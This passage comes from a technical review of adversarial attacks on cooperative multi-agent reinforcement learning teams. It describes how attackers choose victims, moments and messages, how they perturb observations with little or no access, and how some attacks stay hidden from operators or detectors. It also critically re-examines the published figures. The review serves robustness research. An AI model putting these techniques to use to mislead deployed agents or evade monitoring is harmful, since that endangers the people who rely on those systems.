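This search needs only the outputs of Q̃, not its derivatives, so it suits a choice among separate agents and actions. However, the numbers are only labels, so half the difference between agent 6 and agent 2 has no meaning. The search is also hardly necessary when there are few victims. On the map 3s5z, which has eight units on each side, a living unit has up to 13 actions. There are therefore at most 8 × 13 = 104 options with one victim and 28 × 13² = 4,732 with two, few enough to check them all. In Zhou and Liu's test with one victim, a QMIX team won 39%, 32% and 29% of its games against searches with populations of 10, 400 and 1,000, differences of a game or two.

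The quality of Q̃ matters more. QMIX's mixing network is trained to estimate value for agents that choose their best actions, so its estimate may be wrong when agents make mistakes. Zhou and Liu trained a separate estimate with Sarsa, a method that learns the value of continuing with the current policies. It moves Q̃(s, a) towards r + γQ̃(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action that the team actually takes next. They had the agents take some random actions during data collection so that the data included mistakes.

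The new Sarsa estimate helped attacks most against value decomposition networks (VDN), whose individual values, as Amato noted, do not estimate any particular return. On 3s5z with one victim, the VDN team won 42% of its games when the sum of those values guided the attack and 6% when the Sarsa estimate did. For QMIX, the figures were 48% and 32%.

Once RTCA has chosen its victims and target actions, it takes one FGSM step on each victim's observation, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The step makes the target action more probable and the original action less probable. The attacker needs the victims' weights, the true state of the game and the action that every other agent is about to take.

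Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with attacks on random victims, also redrawn at every step. One of these was plain FGSM. Another was PAAD, in which a trained "director" proposes harmful actions and a gradient step brings them about. The figures are the percentages of games that the team won:

| Map and training algorithm | No attack | FGSM, one random victim | PAAD, one random victim | RTCA, one chosen victim | FGSM, two random victims | RTCA, two chosen victims |
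|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, QMIX | 97 | 90 | 77 | 84 | 42 | 29 |
| 8m, VDN | 100 | 68 | 87 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| 2s3z, QMIX | 97 | 65 | 87 | 52 | 13 | 10 |
| 2s3z, VDN | 90 | 45 | 48 | 52 | 3 | 6 |
| 3s5z, QMIX | 90 | 65 | 65 | 32 | 13 | 0 |
| 3s5z, VDN | 84 | 42 | 52 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3s6z, QMIX | 90 | 61 | 48 | 35 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 93 | 62 | 66 | 47 | 14 | 8 |

Each figure comes from about 32 games, so one game changes a figure by about three percentage points. The gap between 65% and 32% on 3s5z would rarely arise by chance, but the gap between 65% and 52% on 2s3z easily could.

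Choosing the victim and its action well lowered the average win rate from 62% to 47%. Adding a second victim at random lowered it from 62% to 14%. On these maps, the number of victims matters more than which agents they are. On 8m, where all eight units are identical marines, the choice made little difference with one victim. Zhou and Liu suggest that several marines may be critical at once, so a random draw often picks a critical one.

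The comparison also does not show how much of RTCA's advantage comes from choosing the agent, because RTCA chooses the action as well, while FGSM pushes the victim towards any other action. Perturbing random victims towards RTCA's worst actions would have separated the two effects. In a test on 3s5z with all eight units as victims, which removed the choice of agent, PAAD did slightly more harm than RTCA, cutting the QMIX team's return to 8.3 compared with 9.1. RTCA's actions were therefore no more harmful than PAAD's, which suggests that RTCA's advantage with one victim came from choosing the right unit. But Zhou and Liu had trained PAAD's director with every agent as a victim, which favoured PAAD in the test with eight victims and put it at a disadvantage in the test with one.

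The damaging mistakes seem to depend more on the game than on the team. When Zhou and Liu attacked VDN teams using a Q̃ learned from QMIX games, the teams won 29% of their games on 8m and 13% on 3s5z. With a Q̃ learned from the VDN teams' own games, they won 68% on 8m and 6% on 3s5z. An attacker could therefore learn which errors are damaging by watching a different team, although the final FGSM step still requires the victim's weights.

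RTCA halved the QMIX team's wins on 2s3z, whereas Lin and colleagues' attack left a similar team with none. Lin and colleagues' attack could change single inputs by much more than 0.1, and it targeted only one agent. Switching between victims may weaken an attack, as it usually did under Pham and colleagues' greedy rule. Zhou and Liu's experiment cannot show whether it does, because every attack they compared switched victims.

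### Forces instead of a list of actions

A robot's motor accepts any force within a range, so an attacker can't check every possible action one by one. *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (2024), by Zhou, Liu and two co-authors, extends the search to this case. It defines critical agents as those through which a slight perturbation greatly disrupts the whole system, and allows them to change over time. The attack uses gradients, differential evolution and a Sarsa estimate to find the critical agents and their worst joint action, then perturbs the agents' observations to make them take it. The researchers tested the attack on two training algorithms in three environments, two of them related to industry, and report that it caused more disruption than existing attacks.

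Since a victim can come close to a continuous target action without reaching it, *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the squared distance between the victim's action and the target:

Σᵢ ‖πⁱ(sⁱ + δⁱ) − aⁱ\*‖², with ‖δⁱ‖ ≤ ε for each victim i.

The attack first finds the harmful action aⁱ\*, then uses PGD to find δⁱ. The teams in this study have a safety cost as well as a reward. One version of the attack chooses actions that raise the predicted safety cost. Another chooses harmful actions that keep the predicted task reward high, so an operator who watches only the team return could miss the attack entirely.

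### Perturbing observations and actions together

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, asked whether an attacker gains by altering an agent's action as well as its observation. Their attack has two stages at each time step. It first searches for an altered observation s\* within a budget ε_s, using PGD to raise

−0.01 Q(s′, μ(s′)) + 0.99 ‖μ(s′) − a₀‖.

In this formula, μ is the agents' policy, a₀ is the original joint action and Q is the critic from training. The first term rewards a low predicted return, and the second rewards an action far from the original, in case the critic is wrong. The second stage starts from μ(s\*), the action that the false observation produces, and uses a similar formula to change the action directly by up to ε_a.

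The researchers tested this in the particle environments, with three agents chasing one prey and six agents chasing two. They used MADDPG and FACMAC, an algorithm that combines MADDPG's actors with a mixing network like QMIX's. The budgets were 0.02 for observations and 0.05 for actions, and the attack drew its victims at random. These are the average returns for the three-agent FACMAC team, which collected 194.7 without an attack:

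| Victims | Random signs on the observation | Optimised observation | Optimised action | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 186.1 | 189.4 | 190.5 | 184.6 |
| Two | 183.4 | 185.4 | 187.7 | 179.6 |
| Three | 180.6 | 189.2 | 179.3 | 175.4 |

Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of about 90. An average over 2,500 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 1.8, and two averages need to differ by about 5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The joint attack certainly did some harm, lowering the return by 9.9% with three victims. The return was lower under the joint attack than under the action attack alone (175.4 compared with 179.3), but that difference of 3.9 could be chance.

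The first two columns compare the optimised observation perturbation with random signs, which move every input up or down by the full budget and so provide the equal-size control that the c-MBA experiments lacked. Random signs did more harm in all 12 combinations of undefended team and number of victims, so the optimisation failed to find the harmful directions. Guo and colleagues also found that the optimised perturbation typically moved the victims' actions less than random signs did.

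One likely cause is that the critic receives the altered observation s′ while the environment stays in the true state. The search can then lower Q by making s′ resemble a worse situation, without making the action worse in the true state.

The combined attack also had the budgets of both separate attacks in these tests. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues fixed the total budget, ε_s + ε_a, at five levels from 0.02 to 0.10 and split each total in 11 ways, with all three FACMAC agents as victims. A total of 0.06, split evenly, did about as much harm as an action change of 0.08 or an observation change of 0.04, so the combination beat the action attack but not the observation attack.

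Guo and colleagues argue that the combination is still harder to detect, because no single number changes by more than 0.03. But the attacker needs access to the agent's actions as well as its observations. The total is also a questionable measure, because it adds a limit on 16 observed numbers to a limit on the two numbers in an action.

They also report that the attack lowered the return by a larger percentage in three-agent MADDPG teams trained to resist perturbations, and suggest that better training gives the attacker more precise gradients. But in absolute terms, with three victims, the team trained against PAAD still had a higher return (130.7) than the undefended team (127.3).

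### Choosing a harmful change to a message

In early work on altered messages, researchers paid little attention to which message to alter. Tu and colleagues (2021) studied systems trained without reinforcement learning and perturbed the messages broadcast to all their members. Xue and colleagues (2022) trained a network to perturb the messages of learning agents, and Sun and colleagues (2023) altered only the messages that one victim received. All three groups chose in advance which messages to alter, while Ma and Li (2023) worked with teams so small that there was only one message to perturb.

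Standen and colleagues instead choose the message, the victim and the time step from the network's gradients, without training an adversary. They begin with the choice of loss. Let p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b) be the probability that the victim's values imply for action a, and let a₀ be its original choice. The attacker alters the messages so as to raise one of three losses:

- Untargeted: L_u = −log p(a₀)
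- Maximum: L_m = log p(a_worst), where a_worst is the action with the lowest value
- Weighted: L_w = Σ_a w(a) log p(a), where w(a) = (Q(a₀) − Q(a)) / Σ_b (Q(a₀) − Q(b))

The untargeted loss, the usual one for FGSM and PGD, does not depend on which action replaces the original. The maximum loss targets the worst action, which would do the most damage but may be hard to induce. The weighted loss is a compromise that gives each action a weight proportional to how much worse it is than the original.

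Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, pass it on the right or drive into it, and that its values for these actions are accurate. The last three columns of the table show how much each loss rises per unit increase in the value of each action:

| Action | Value | Probability | Untargeted | Maximum | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 2.00 | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
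| Pass on the right | 1.98 | 0.46 | +0.46 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| Drive into the obstacle | 0.00 | 0.06 | +0.06 | +0.94 | +0.93 |

The untargeted loss gives seven times as much weight to raising the value of passing on the right as to raising the value of a crash. A shift of only 0.02 is also enough to change the robot's choice from left to right. The attack then counts as a success because the action has changed, but the team loses only 0.02 of its expected return of 2.00, or 1%. If the two routes had equal values, it would lose nothing. In a crash, the team would lose its entire expected return, but to cause one the attacker would have to close a gap of 2.00, which is a hundred times as large.

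The maximum and weighted losses are nearly equal in this example because only one action is bad. If passing on the right were worth 0.50, the weighted loss would put 43% of its weight on that action and 57% on the crash, so the attacker could aim for whichever of the two bad actions is easier to cause.

Standen and colleagues' printed formula for the maximum loss differs from their description of it, and the version above follows the description. The printed numerator contains the largest gap between values instead of the worst action's value. With two actions, increasing that expression would strengthen the agent's preference for its original action. Their attack changed 99% of the targeted actions in one two-action task, so the experiments presumably used the loss they describe.

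### Ranking messages, victims and time steps

The same gradient that shapes the perturbation also ranks the targets. For the message that agent i receives from agent j, the attacker computes

P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂mₖ|,

where mₖ is the k-th number in the message. This measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in that message. The attacker selects the messages with the highest scores, takes as victim the agent whose selected messages have the largest total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more frequent attacks.

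Standen and colleagues ran their experiments in five environments. In navigation, three agents must find and reach a location on a grid. In PredatorPrey, three predators cooperate to catch six prey that move at random. One version allows only horizontal and vertical moves on a grid, while another also allows diagonal moves and doesn't limit agents to fixed grid positions. In TrafficJunction, vehicles follow crossing routes, and each can only stop or go. The small version has up to five vehicles and one intersection, and the large one has up to 20 vehicles and four intersections. The team loses 10 points for every collision.

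The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), in which agents learn to send short codes. Each code here was two symbols, each +1 or −1. The attacker used PGD with 20 steps to change the messages by an L2 distance of up to 1.

For comparison, the researchers took six timing rules from research on single agents. One, from 2017, attacks when the gap between the agent's highest and lowest values is large, on the reasoning that the choice of action then matters. The researchers also used each rule to choose the victim, and combined it with random messages and the untargeted loss. They ran every attack at about 25%, 50% and 75% of time steps. These are the team returns at 75%, where "new" means the stronger of the maximum and weighted versions and "earlier" means the strongest of the six rules:

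| Environment | Shared observations: no attack | New | Earlier | RIAL: no attack | New | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| PredatorPrey, grid | 42.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| PredatorPrey, diagonal | 35.6 | 17.1 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 29.7 | about 35 |
| TrafficJunction, small | −1.33 | −18.3 | −16.6 | −1.85 | −2.08 | −2.10 |
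| TrafficJunction, large | −28.2 | −190.4 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −27.1 | −32.8 |

Standen and colleagues tested 30 scenarios, which combined five environments, two ways of communicating and three attack rates. They report that the full set of methods had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, where it improved on the earlier rules by an average of 42%. In the other half, it was no better than the alternatives, or worse. Ranking the messages matched or beat picking them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios. The clearest gain was in diagonal PredatorPrey with shared observations, where ranking lowered the return from 20.8 to 17.1 at the highest attack rate with the weighted loss. With three agents, a victim has only two teammates, so there are few messages to rank.

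RIAL teams were much harder to disrupt. In PredatorPrey and small TrafficJunction, none of the attacks significantly changed the number of prey caught or the number of collisions. Part of the reason is that valid messages lie at least 2 apart, so a change of length 1 can move a message at most halfway to another valid one. Replacing each message with the nearest valid one would remove any change shorter than 1.

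In navigation, attacking a quarter of the time steps often helped the team. With shared observations, five of the eight attacks raised the return from 1.56 to between 1.97 and 2.04. When the agents' value estimates are this unreliable, ranking time steps by gradient finds moments when an agent is easy to influence, but influencing it then may not harm the team.

### Changing every action without doing harm

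The large junction separates ease of influence from harm most clearly. With shared observations and 75% of time steps under attack, the results were as follows:

| How the attack chose victims and moments | Actions changed | Team return | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| High ratio of best to worst value | 100% | −29.2 | 0.17 |
| Skewed values | 100% | −30.8 | 0.22 |
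| High best value | 100% | −43.6 | 1.52 |
| Large gap between best and worst value | 96% | −261.1 | 22.0 |
| Gradient ranking with the weighted loss | 99% | −190.4 | 15.3 |

The four earlier rules in this table used the same loss and random messages, and nearly every attack changed the victim's action. But one rule caused 22 collisions per episode and another caused almost none. Changing whether a vehicle stops or goes has little effect on an empty stretch of road, but it can cause a collision when the vehicle is about to enter an occupied intersection.

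The choice of vehicle probably matters more in these figures than the choice of moment, because two rules that each attack 75% of time steps must overlap on at least half of all time steps. During those steps, they can differ only in which of up to 20 vehicles they pick and which of its messages they alter.

The choice of loss affects this selection too. With only two actions, the maximum and weighted losses are identical, and the untargeted loss pushes the victim in the same direction. But the gradient of the untargeted loss is multiplied by the probability of the action the agent did not choose, while the gradients of the other two are multiplied by the probability of the action it did choose. Ranking by the untargeted loss therefore favours vehicles that are almost equally likely to stop or go, for which a wrong choice tends to do little harm. In the large junction at the 50% rate, that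 ranking left the return at −31.7, compared with −218.4 for the maximum loss.

Since the maximum and weighted losses are the same in this task, any difference between their results comes from chance and imperfect control of the attack rate. Their returns differed by up to about 12%, so smaller differences between attacks in these junctions are weak evidence that one is better. Attack rates are hard to control because the researchers set the thresholds using undisturbed episodes, and the attacks then change the situations the agents meet.

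### Looking further ahead and choosing among more agents

Gradient rankings and RTCA's search both evaluate one time step at a time, although some mistakes do harm only later. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that targets one agent and then, over the next few steps, a group of follow-up agents. A Transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, predicts how much the whole series of attacks would reduce the team's estimated value, and the attack is most likely to begin where the predicted reduction is largest.

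*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to pick a victim and a target action at each step. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward. This method can account for delayed harm and doesn't require access to the victims' networks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that an attacker without access to the policies can do more harm by choosing its targets than by picking them at random.

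Large teams make the choice much harder. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 agents out of 100, and *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that finding the most vulnerable group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The study replaces the chosen agents' policies instead of perturbing their observations, so it identifies the agents the team depends on most, but these may not be easy to mislead through their inputs.

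### Few agents and moments, or many

If a few moments accounted for most of the harm, an attacker who picked them first would gain little by attacking more often. The results for shared observations allow a rough check. With the weighted loss, the harm done at the 25% attack rate, as a share of the harm at 75%, was:

| Environment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|
| TrafficJunction, large | 87% |
| PredatorPrey, diagonal | 63% |
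| PredatorPrey, grid | 26% |
| TrafficJunction, small | 14% |
| Navigation | None: the return rose |

If every attacked step did equal harm, the share would be 33%. The harm is therefore heavily concentrated in certain steps in the large junction, and fairly concentrated in diagonal PredatorPrey. It is spread almost evenly in grid PredatorPrey, while in the small junction the attack did little damage until it was frequent. A low share may also mean that the ranking put the wrong moments first, so these figures may understate the concentration.

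Sensitivity is more evenly spread among the members of small teams. In StarCraft, attacking a second, randomly chosen agent did far more damage than attacking a well-chosen first one. In the three-agent FACMAC team, the joint attack lowered the return by 5.2% with one randomly chosen victim, 7.7% with two and 9.9% with all three, so no single agent accounted for most of the harm.

The large junction differs because most of its 20 vehicles can be misled without harm at any one time, and which ones are dangerous to mislead changes as traffic moves. Perturbing random agents at random times is therefore a reasonably informative test for a small team whose members all contribute throughout. For a large team with brief, local conflicts, the same test could change nearly every action it targets and still miss the perturbations that cause harm.

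## Experiments with little access, and with random noise

Most of the attacks described so far used the agents' network weights, which an outsider would rarely have. Researchers have also tested attackers who know much less. Some record the agents' observations and actions, some record only the observations, and some record nothing. All of them can still alter a victim agent's inputs.

### Attacking through a copy of the policy

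An attacker who has recorded observations and actions can train a surrogate network to imitate the victim's policy. The attacker then uses the surrogate's weights to compute a perturbation and applies it to the victim's observation. This works if the perturbation transfers, meaning that a change that misleads one network also misleads another trained for the same task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues observed such transfer in single-agent tasks, even between agents trained with different algorithms.

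Some systems show much more transfer than others. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) describes a search for starting states that make a simulated robot fail. More than 78% of the states found with one Ant policy also made each of the other Ant policies fail, but states found for HalfCheetah transferred less often.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies surrogates to teams. Its method, AdapAM, works as follows:

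1. Train one surrogate for each agent by adversarial imitation. A second network learns to distinguish the real agent's choices from the surrogate's, and the surrogate adjusts until the two are hard to tell apart.
2. At each time step, use a learned selection policy to pick one victim and then a harmful target action a\* for it.
3. Search for an altered observation õ that makes the surrogate take a\*.

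The search in step 3 uses the Carlini–Wagner method, which minimises

‖o − õ‖ + max( max Z(a) − Z(a\*), 0 ),

where Z(a) is the surrogate's score for action a and the inner maximum covers every action except a\*. The second term is zero once a\* has the highest score. From then on, the search only makes the change smaller.

The study calls this a strict black-box setting because the attacker never sees the weights or the training algorithm. But the attacker can take full control of the victims' actions while training the selection policy. That policy also takes the state of the environment as input at every step and learns from the team's reward. Someone with a copy of the simulator and the trained team could meet these conditions, but someone attacking a deployed team would usually find it hard.

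The researchers attacked QMIX teams at every time step. They compared AdapAM with random perturbations of all the agents and with Lin and colleagues' attack on one fixed agent. The table gives the percentage of games won and, in brackets, the average size of the largest change to any input:

| Task | No attack | AdapAM, one agent | Random, all agents | Lin and colleagues, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
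| StarCraft, 8m | 100 | 0 (0.12) | 6 (0.33) | 32 (0.15) |
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 100 | 0 (0.14) | 0 (0.35) | 25 (0.19) |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 100 | 22 (0.16) | 16 (0.37) | 43 (0.22) |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 28 (0.19) | 23 (0.39) | 47 (0.23) |
| Football, counterattack | 100 | 0 (0.12) | 0 (0.32) | 6 (0.16) |
| Football, three against one | 100 | 0 (0.10) | 0 (0.31) | 21 (0.15) |

An attacker can therefore exploit sensitivity to inputs without having the weights. However, a change of 0.10 to 0.19 is larger than many white-box tests allow. The random perturbations did almost as much harm as AdapAM, and slightly more in the two largest StarCraft teams, but they were two to three times as large and reached every agent.

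In Lin and colleagues' own experiment, their attack left the five-unit team on 2s3z with no wins, but these larger StarCraft teams still won between 25% and 47% of their games under the attack. The teams of 24 and 27 units won most often, as one would expect if large teams depend less on any one member.

The researchers also ran a detector that predicts each agent's likely actions and flags unusual ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. This detector scored 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM and 0.82 to 0.92 against the random perturbations. AdapAM was hardest to detect in the two largest teams, where only one agent among more than 20 behaved oddly at any time.

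### Using observations alone

Without a record of the agents' actions, an attacker cannot train a surrogate by imitation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an attacker can still do harm by making the agents' observations disagree.

In StarCraft, for example, a team does best when its units all shoot at the weakest enemy. Suppose a team has two units, enemy A has health 0.50, and enemy B has health 0.54. Both units should shoot at A. With ε = 0.03, an attacker can show the first unit 0.47 for A and 0.57 for B, and the second unit 0.53 for A and 0.51 for B. The first unit still shoots at A, but the second now shoots at B.

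The researchers' Misalign attack finds such disagreements automatically:

1. Record the observations of all the agents under attack. Most of the tests used 5,000 time steps.
2. Train a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from the other agents' observations, written o₋ᵢ. Training minimises the average squared error, J(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖².
3. At each later time step, use PGD to find the perturbation δ that makes J(o + δ) as large as possible while changing no number by more than ε.

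The perturbation changes both the input and the target of each prediction, because f predicts each altered observation from the other altered observations. Suppose two agents see the same object at position x, and f copies one agent's reading to predict the other's. The error is then (δ₂ − δ₁)², which is largest when one reading rises by ε and the other falls by ε, so that the agents disagree about the object's position by 2ε.

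J does not include the agents' policies or rewards, so the attack can lower the team return only if the agents rely on the information it distorts. The agents' observations must also overlap, because f cannot predict what one agent sees if the others see nothing related to it.

An attacker who can reach only some of the agents can use f to choose which ones to attack. Andam and colleagues chose the agents whose observations f predicted best. Attacking these agents instead of random ones, with the fixed perturbations described below, lowered the return by a further 11.5% of its normal level on average in level-based foraging, and by about 6% in the robot warehouse and in StarCraft.

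### Using no information at all

The Hadamard attack does not require any recording. It takes its name from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two rows is zero. The attacker gives each agent a different row, multiplied by ε. For three agents with four inputs each, the perturbations could be:

- δ₁ = ε(1, 1, 1, 1)
- δ₂ = ε(1, −1, 1, −1)
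- δ₃ = ε(1, 1, −1, −1)

The dot products are:

- δ₁ · δ₂ = ε²(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0
- δ₁ · δ₃ = ε²(1 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 0
- δ₂ · δ₃ = ε²(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0

The attack changes every input by the full budget, ε. Any two agents receive the same error on half of their inputs and opposite errors on the other half, which moves their readings on those inputs 2ε apart. The attacker doesn't need to know what any input means.

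Three or more such rows can be exactly orthogonal only if the number of inputs, d, is a multiple of four. For three orthogonal rows a, b and c, the sum of (aₖ + bₖ)(aₖ + cₖ) over all d positions is a·a + a·c + b·a + b·c = d. Each term in the sum is either 0 or 4, so d must be a multiple of four. The foraging agents had 15 or 18 inputs and the warehouse agents had 71, 183 or 351, none of which is a multiple of four. In those tasks, an attacker who changes every input by ε can make three or more perturbations only approximately orthogonal, for example by truncating longer rows to d entries.

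Rows of random 1s and −1s would also be roughly orthogonal. The dot product of two such rows typically has a magnitude of about 19 over 351 inputs, or 5% of its maximum, and about 4 over 15 inputs, or 26%. Hadamard rows therefore have a clearer advantage when observations are short.

### How the attacks compared

Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on 22 tasks: ten in level-based foraging, six in the robot warehouse and six in StarCraft. Most of the teams used MAPPO. They also tested QMIX in foraging and StarCraft, but not in the warehouse, where it did not learn the tasks. For each setting, they ran 50 episodes and averaged the middle half of the returns, which limits the influence of unusual episodes.

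They compared their methods with a white-box attack, an attack through an imitation surrogate, and random noise:

- **Foraging:** In six of the ten tasks, Misalign or Hadamard did at least as much harm as the imitation attack.
- **Warehouse:** The new attacks came close to the imitation attack in all but one of the tasks. Misalign became more effective as the agents' field of view widened, while Hadamard did slightly better with the narrowest view.
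- **StarCraft:** Misalign did more harm than the imitation attack at many budgets in five of the six tasks. In two tasks, 10m_vs_11m and zerg_5_vs_5, it came close to the white-box attack.

An attack that uses less information can thus be more effective than one that uses more, so a team that withstands a surrogate attack may still be vulnerable to less informed attackers. A surrogate attack may change an agent's action without doing the team much harm, whereas Misalign targets information that the agents share.

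Misalign affected MAPPO and QMIX teams almost equally in foraging, but in StarCraft it tended to harm QMIX teams more at large budgets. As few as 1,000 time steps of observations were often enough to train f, and using 100,000 did not consistently improve the attack. By contrast, Pham and colleagues recorded a million transitions for their main environment model. If foraging episodes have the usual limit of 50 steps, an attacker could collect 1,000 steps in as few as 20 episodes.

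### Episode length

A foraging team that collects all its food late can earn the same return as one that collects it early. Andam and colleagues therefore also measured how much longer episodes lasted under the Misalign attack. The figures are percentage changes from normal:

| Grid and field of view | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, full view | 5.9 | 75.9 | 193.2 | 285.8 |
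| 8×8, full view, cooperative | 10.6 | 188.6 | 226.8 | 226.8 |
| 8×8, two cells | 5.2 | 44.3 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| 8×8, two cells, cooperative | 9.6 | 152.5 | 170.9 | 170.9 |
| 8×8, one cell | 1.3 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| 10×10, full view | 0.7 | 29.4 | 49.4 | 110.9 |
| 10×10, full view, cooperative | 23.5 | 42.1 | 190.9 | 214.9 |
| 10×10, two cells | 12.5 | 20.8 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| 10×10, two cells, cooperative | 34.4 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
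| 10×10, one cell | −5.7 | 7.9 | 16.6 | 22.9 |

In the cooperative versions, agents have to lift the food together, so it does more harm when they disagree about where things are. At both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, episodes lengthened more in each of the four cooperative tasks than in the matching ordinary task.

At ε = 0.1, the change in episode length ranges from −5.7% to +34%, though some of this spread is probably chance. For the ordinary 10×10 team with a two-cell view, episodes were 12% longer at ε = 0.1, 3% shorter at 0.15 and 14% longer at 0.2. Differences of 10 or 15 percentage points between tasks are therefore weak evidence that one team is more sensitive than another.

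At the largest budgets, the time limit distorts the comparison. Three tasks show exactly the same percentage increase in steps at ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, which suggests that almost every episode ran until the limit. If that limit was 50 steps, the teams took about 15, 29 and 18 steps without an attack, and the 29-step team's increase could not exceed 72%. The 8×8 team with a one-cell view levels off at 12%, perhaps because it already used most of its time without an attack, so a small increase does not necessarily mean that a team is robust.

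### Which of these budgets are small

The foraging budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.75, and the warehouse and StarCraft budgets from 0.03 to 0.2. In the standard foraging software, an observation contains two grid coordinates and a level, all whole numbers, for each agent and each food item. Unless the researchers rescaled these numbers, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a grid cell, which is small. A change of 0.75 is still less than one cell, but it is not small, because it can take a level of 1 most of the way to 2.

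Rounding whole-number inputs would also be a simple defence, since it would remove any change below 0.5. The foraging results up to ε = 0.25 therefore depend on feeding the networks values that the game never produces. In the standard warehouse software, 69 of the 71 inputs for the narrowest view are flags, and the other two are grid coordinates. Rounding would remove every perturbation tested there.

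It would not work in StarCraft, where positions and health vary continuously. If the software scales distances as on 2s3z, a budget of 0.03 allows an error of about 0.3 game units, which is small, but a budget of 0.2 allows an error of almost a third of the usual shooting range.

### Random noise compared with optimised attacks

Optimised changes had a large advantage over random ones in the linear example with 96 inputs, but in experiments on trained teams that advantage varies widely. The last column gives the harm from noise when the harm from the optimised attack is set at 100:

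| Task | Noise | Optimised attack | Harm from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, one leg | Uniform | c-MBA | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | Uniform | c-MBA | 70 |
| Three FACMAC agents chasing prey | Random signs, full budget | Observation part of SAJA | About 260 |
| StarCraft, 8m | Random, all agents | AdapAM, one agent | 86 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | Random, all agents | AdapAM, one agent | 113 |

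These figures come from different attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the tasks by sensitivity. In the chasing task, the optimised attack was poor. In the StarCraft tests, noise had an advantage because it reached every agent and made larger changes. Optimisation did much better than noise only in Ant, and even there the uniform noise was smaller on average than the attack.

The changes in Andam and colleagues' comparison also differed in size. They drew their independent noise from an exponential distribution, set so that 99% of the values were below ε. Its mean is ε / 4.6, so the average change is about a fifth of ε, whereas the Hadamard attack changes every input by the full ε. The Hadamard attack did more harm than the noise throughout foraging and the warehouse, but this may be partly because its changes were larger.

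Their correlated noise is a better control. Each perturbation moves gradually towards +ε, with small random steps along the way, and becomes almost a constant offset, so it resembles a miscalibrated sensor more than independent noise does. But the drift is slow at small budgets. With ε = 0.03, noise that starts at zero reaches only about a quarter of its final size after ten steps. The researchers reported only the more harmful kind of noise at each budget, so the separate effect of correlation is unknown. In three of the six StarCraft tasks, Hadamard had trouble outperforming this stronger baseline by a significant margin.

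*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compared uniform noise with a trained adversary on agents that collect data from sensors. At budgets of 0.025 and 0.05, the adversary generally did more harm. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Gaussian noise an essential baseline but relatively easy to mitigate. Withstanding this noise is therefore a minimum requirement for a team, and gives little assurance that the team can handle errors that persist or are shared between inputs.

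### Whether anyone would attack this way

An attacker who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings could do more harm by freezing them, sending zeros or perhaps taking over the robot than by changing them by 0.05. A small change is worthwhile only if the attacker needs to hide from someone who is checking the inputs. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues pointed out that attackers usually cannot modify another agent's observations directly, and attacked through an opponent's behaviour instead. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks through agents that belong to neither side. Andam and colleagues similarly argue that obtaining the weights needed for a white-box attack would already count as a successful attack.

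This objection is strong if the experiments are meant to predict what attackers will do, but much weaker if they are meant to show how a team handles wrong inputs. Inputs can be wrong without an attacker, because sensors drift, messages arrive late and cameras fail. However, these faults are not chosen to do the most harm, so white-box results can make ordinary errors seem more dangerous than they are.

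The Hadamard pattern resembles poor sensor calibration because it gives each sensor a fixed error that differs between agents, so the results are also relevant to faults. The pattern did substantial harm in many tasks even though it was not fitted to the policies, so harmful directions cannot be very rare in those teams. However, real calibration errors would seldom reach the full budget on every input, and they would not give binary flags fractional values.

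### Late observations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, tested delayed observations in three particle tasks and three StarCraft tasks. In their model, information about each teammate, enemy or object has its own random delay. An agent may therefore receive an enemy's current position and a teammate's position from three steps ago. Each number was correct when it was observed, so checking the range of each input would not reveal the delays.

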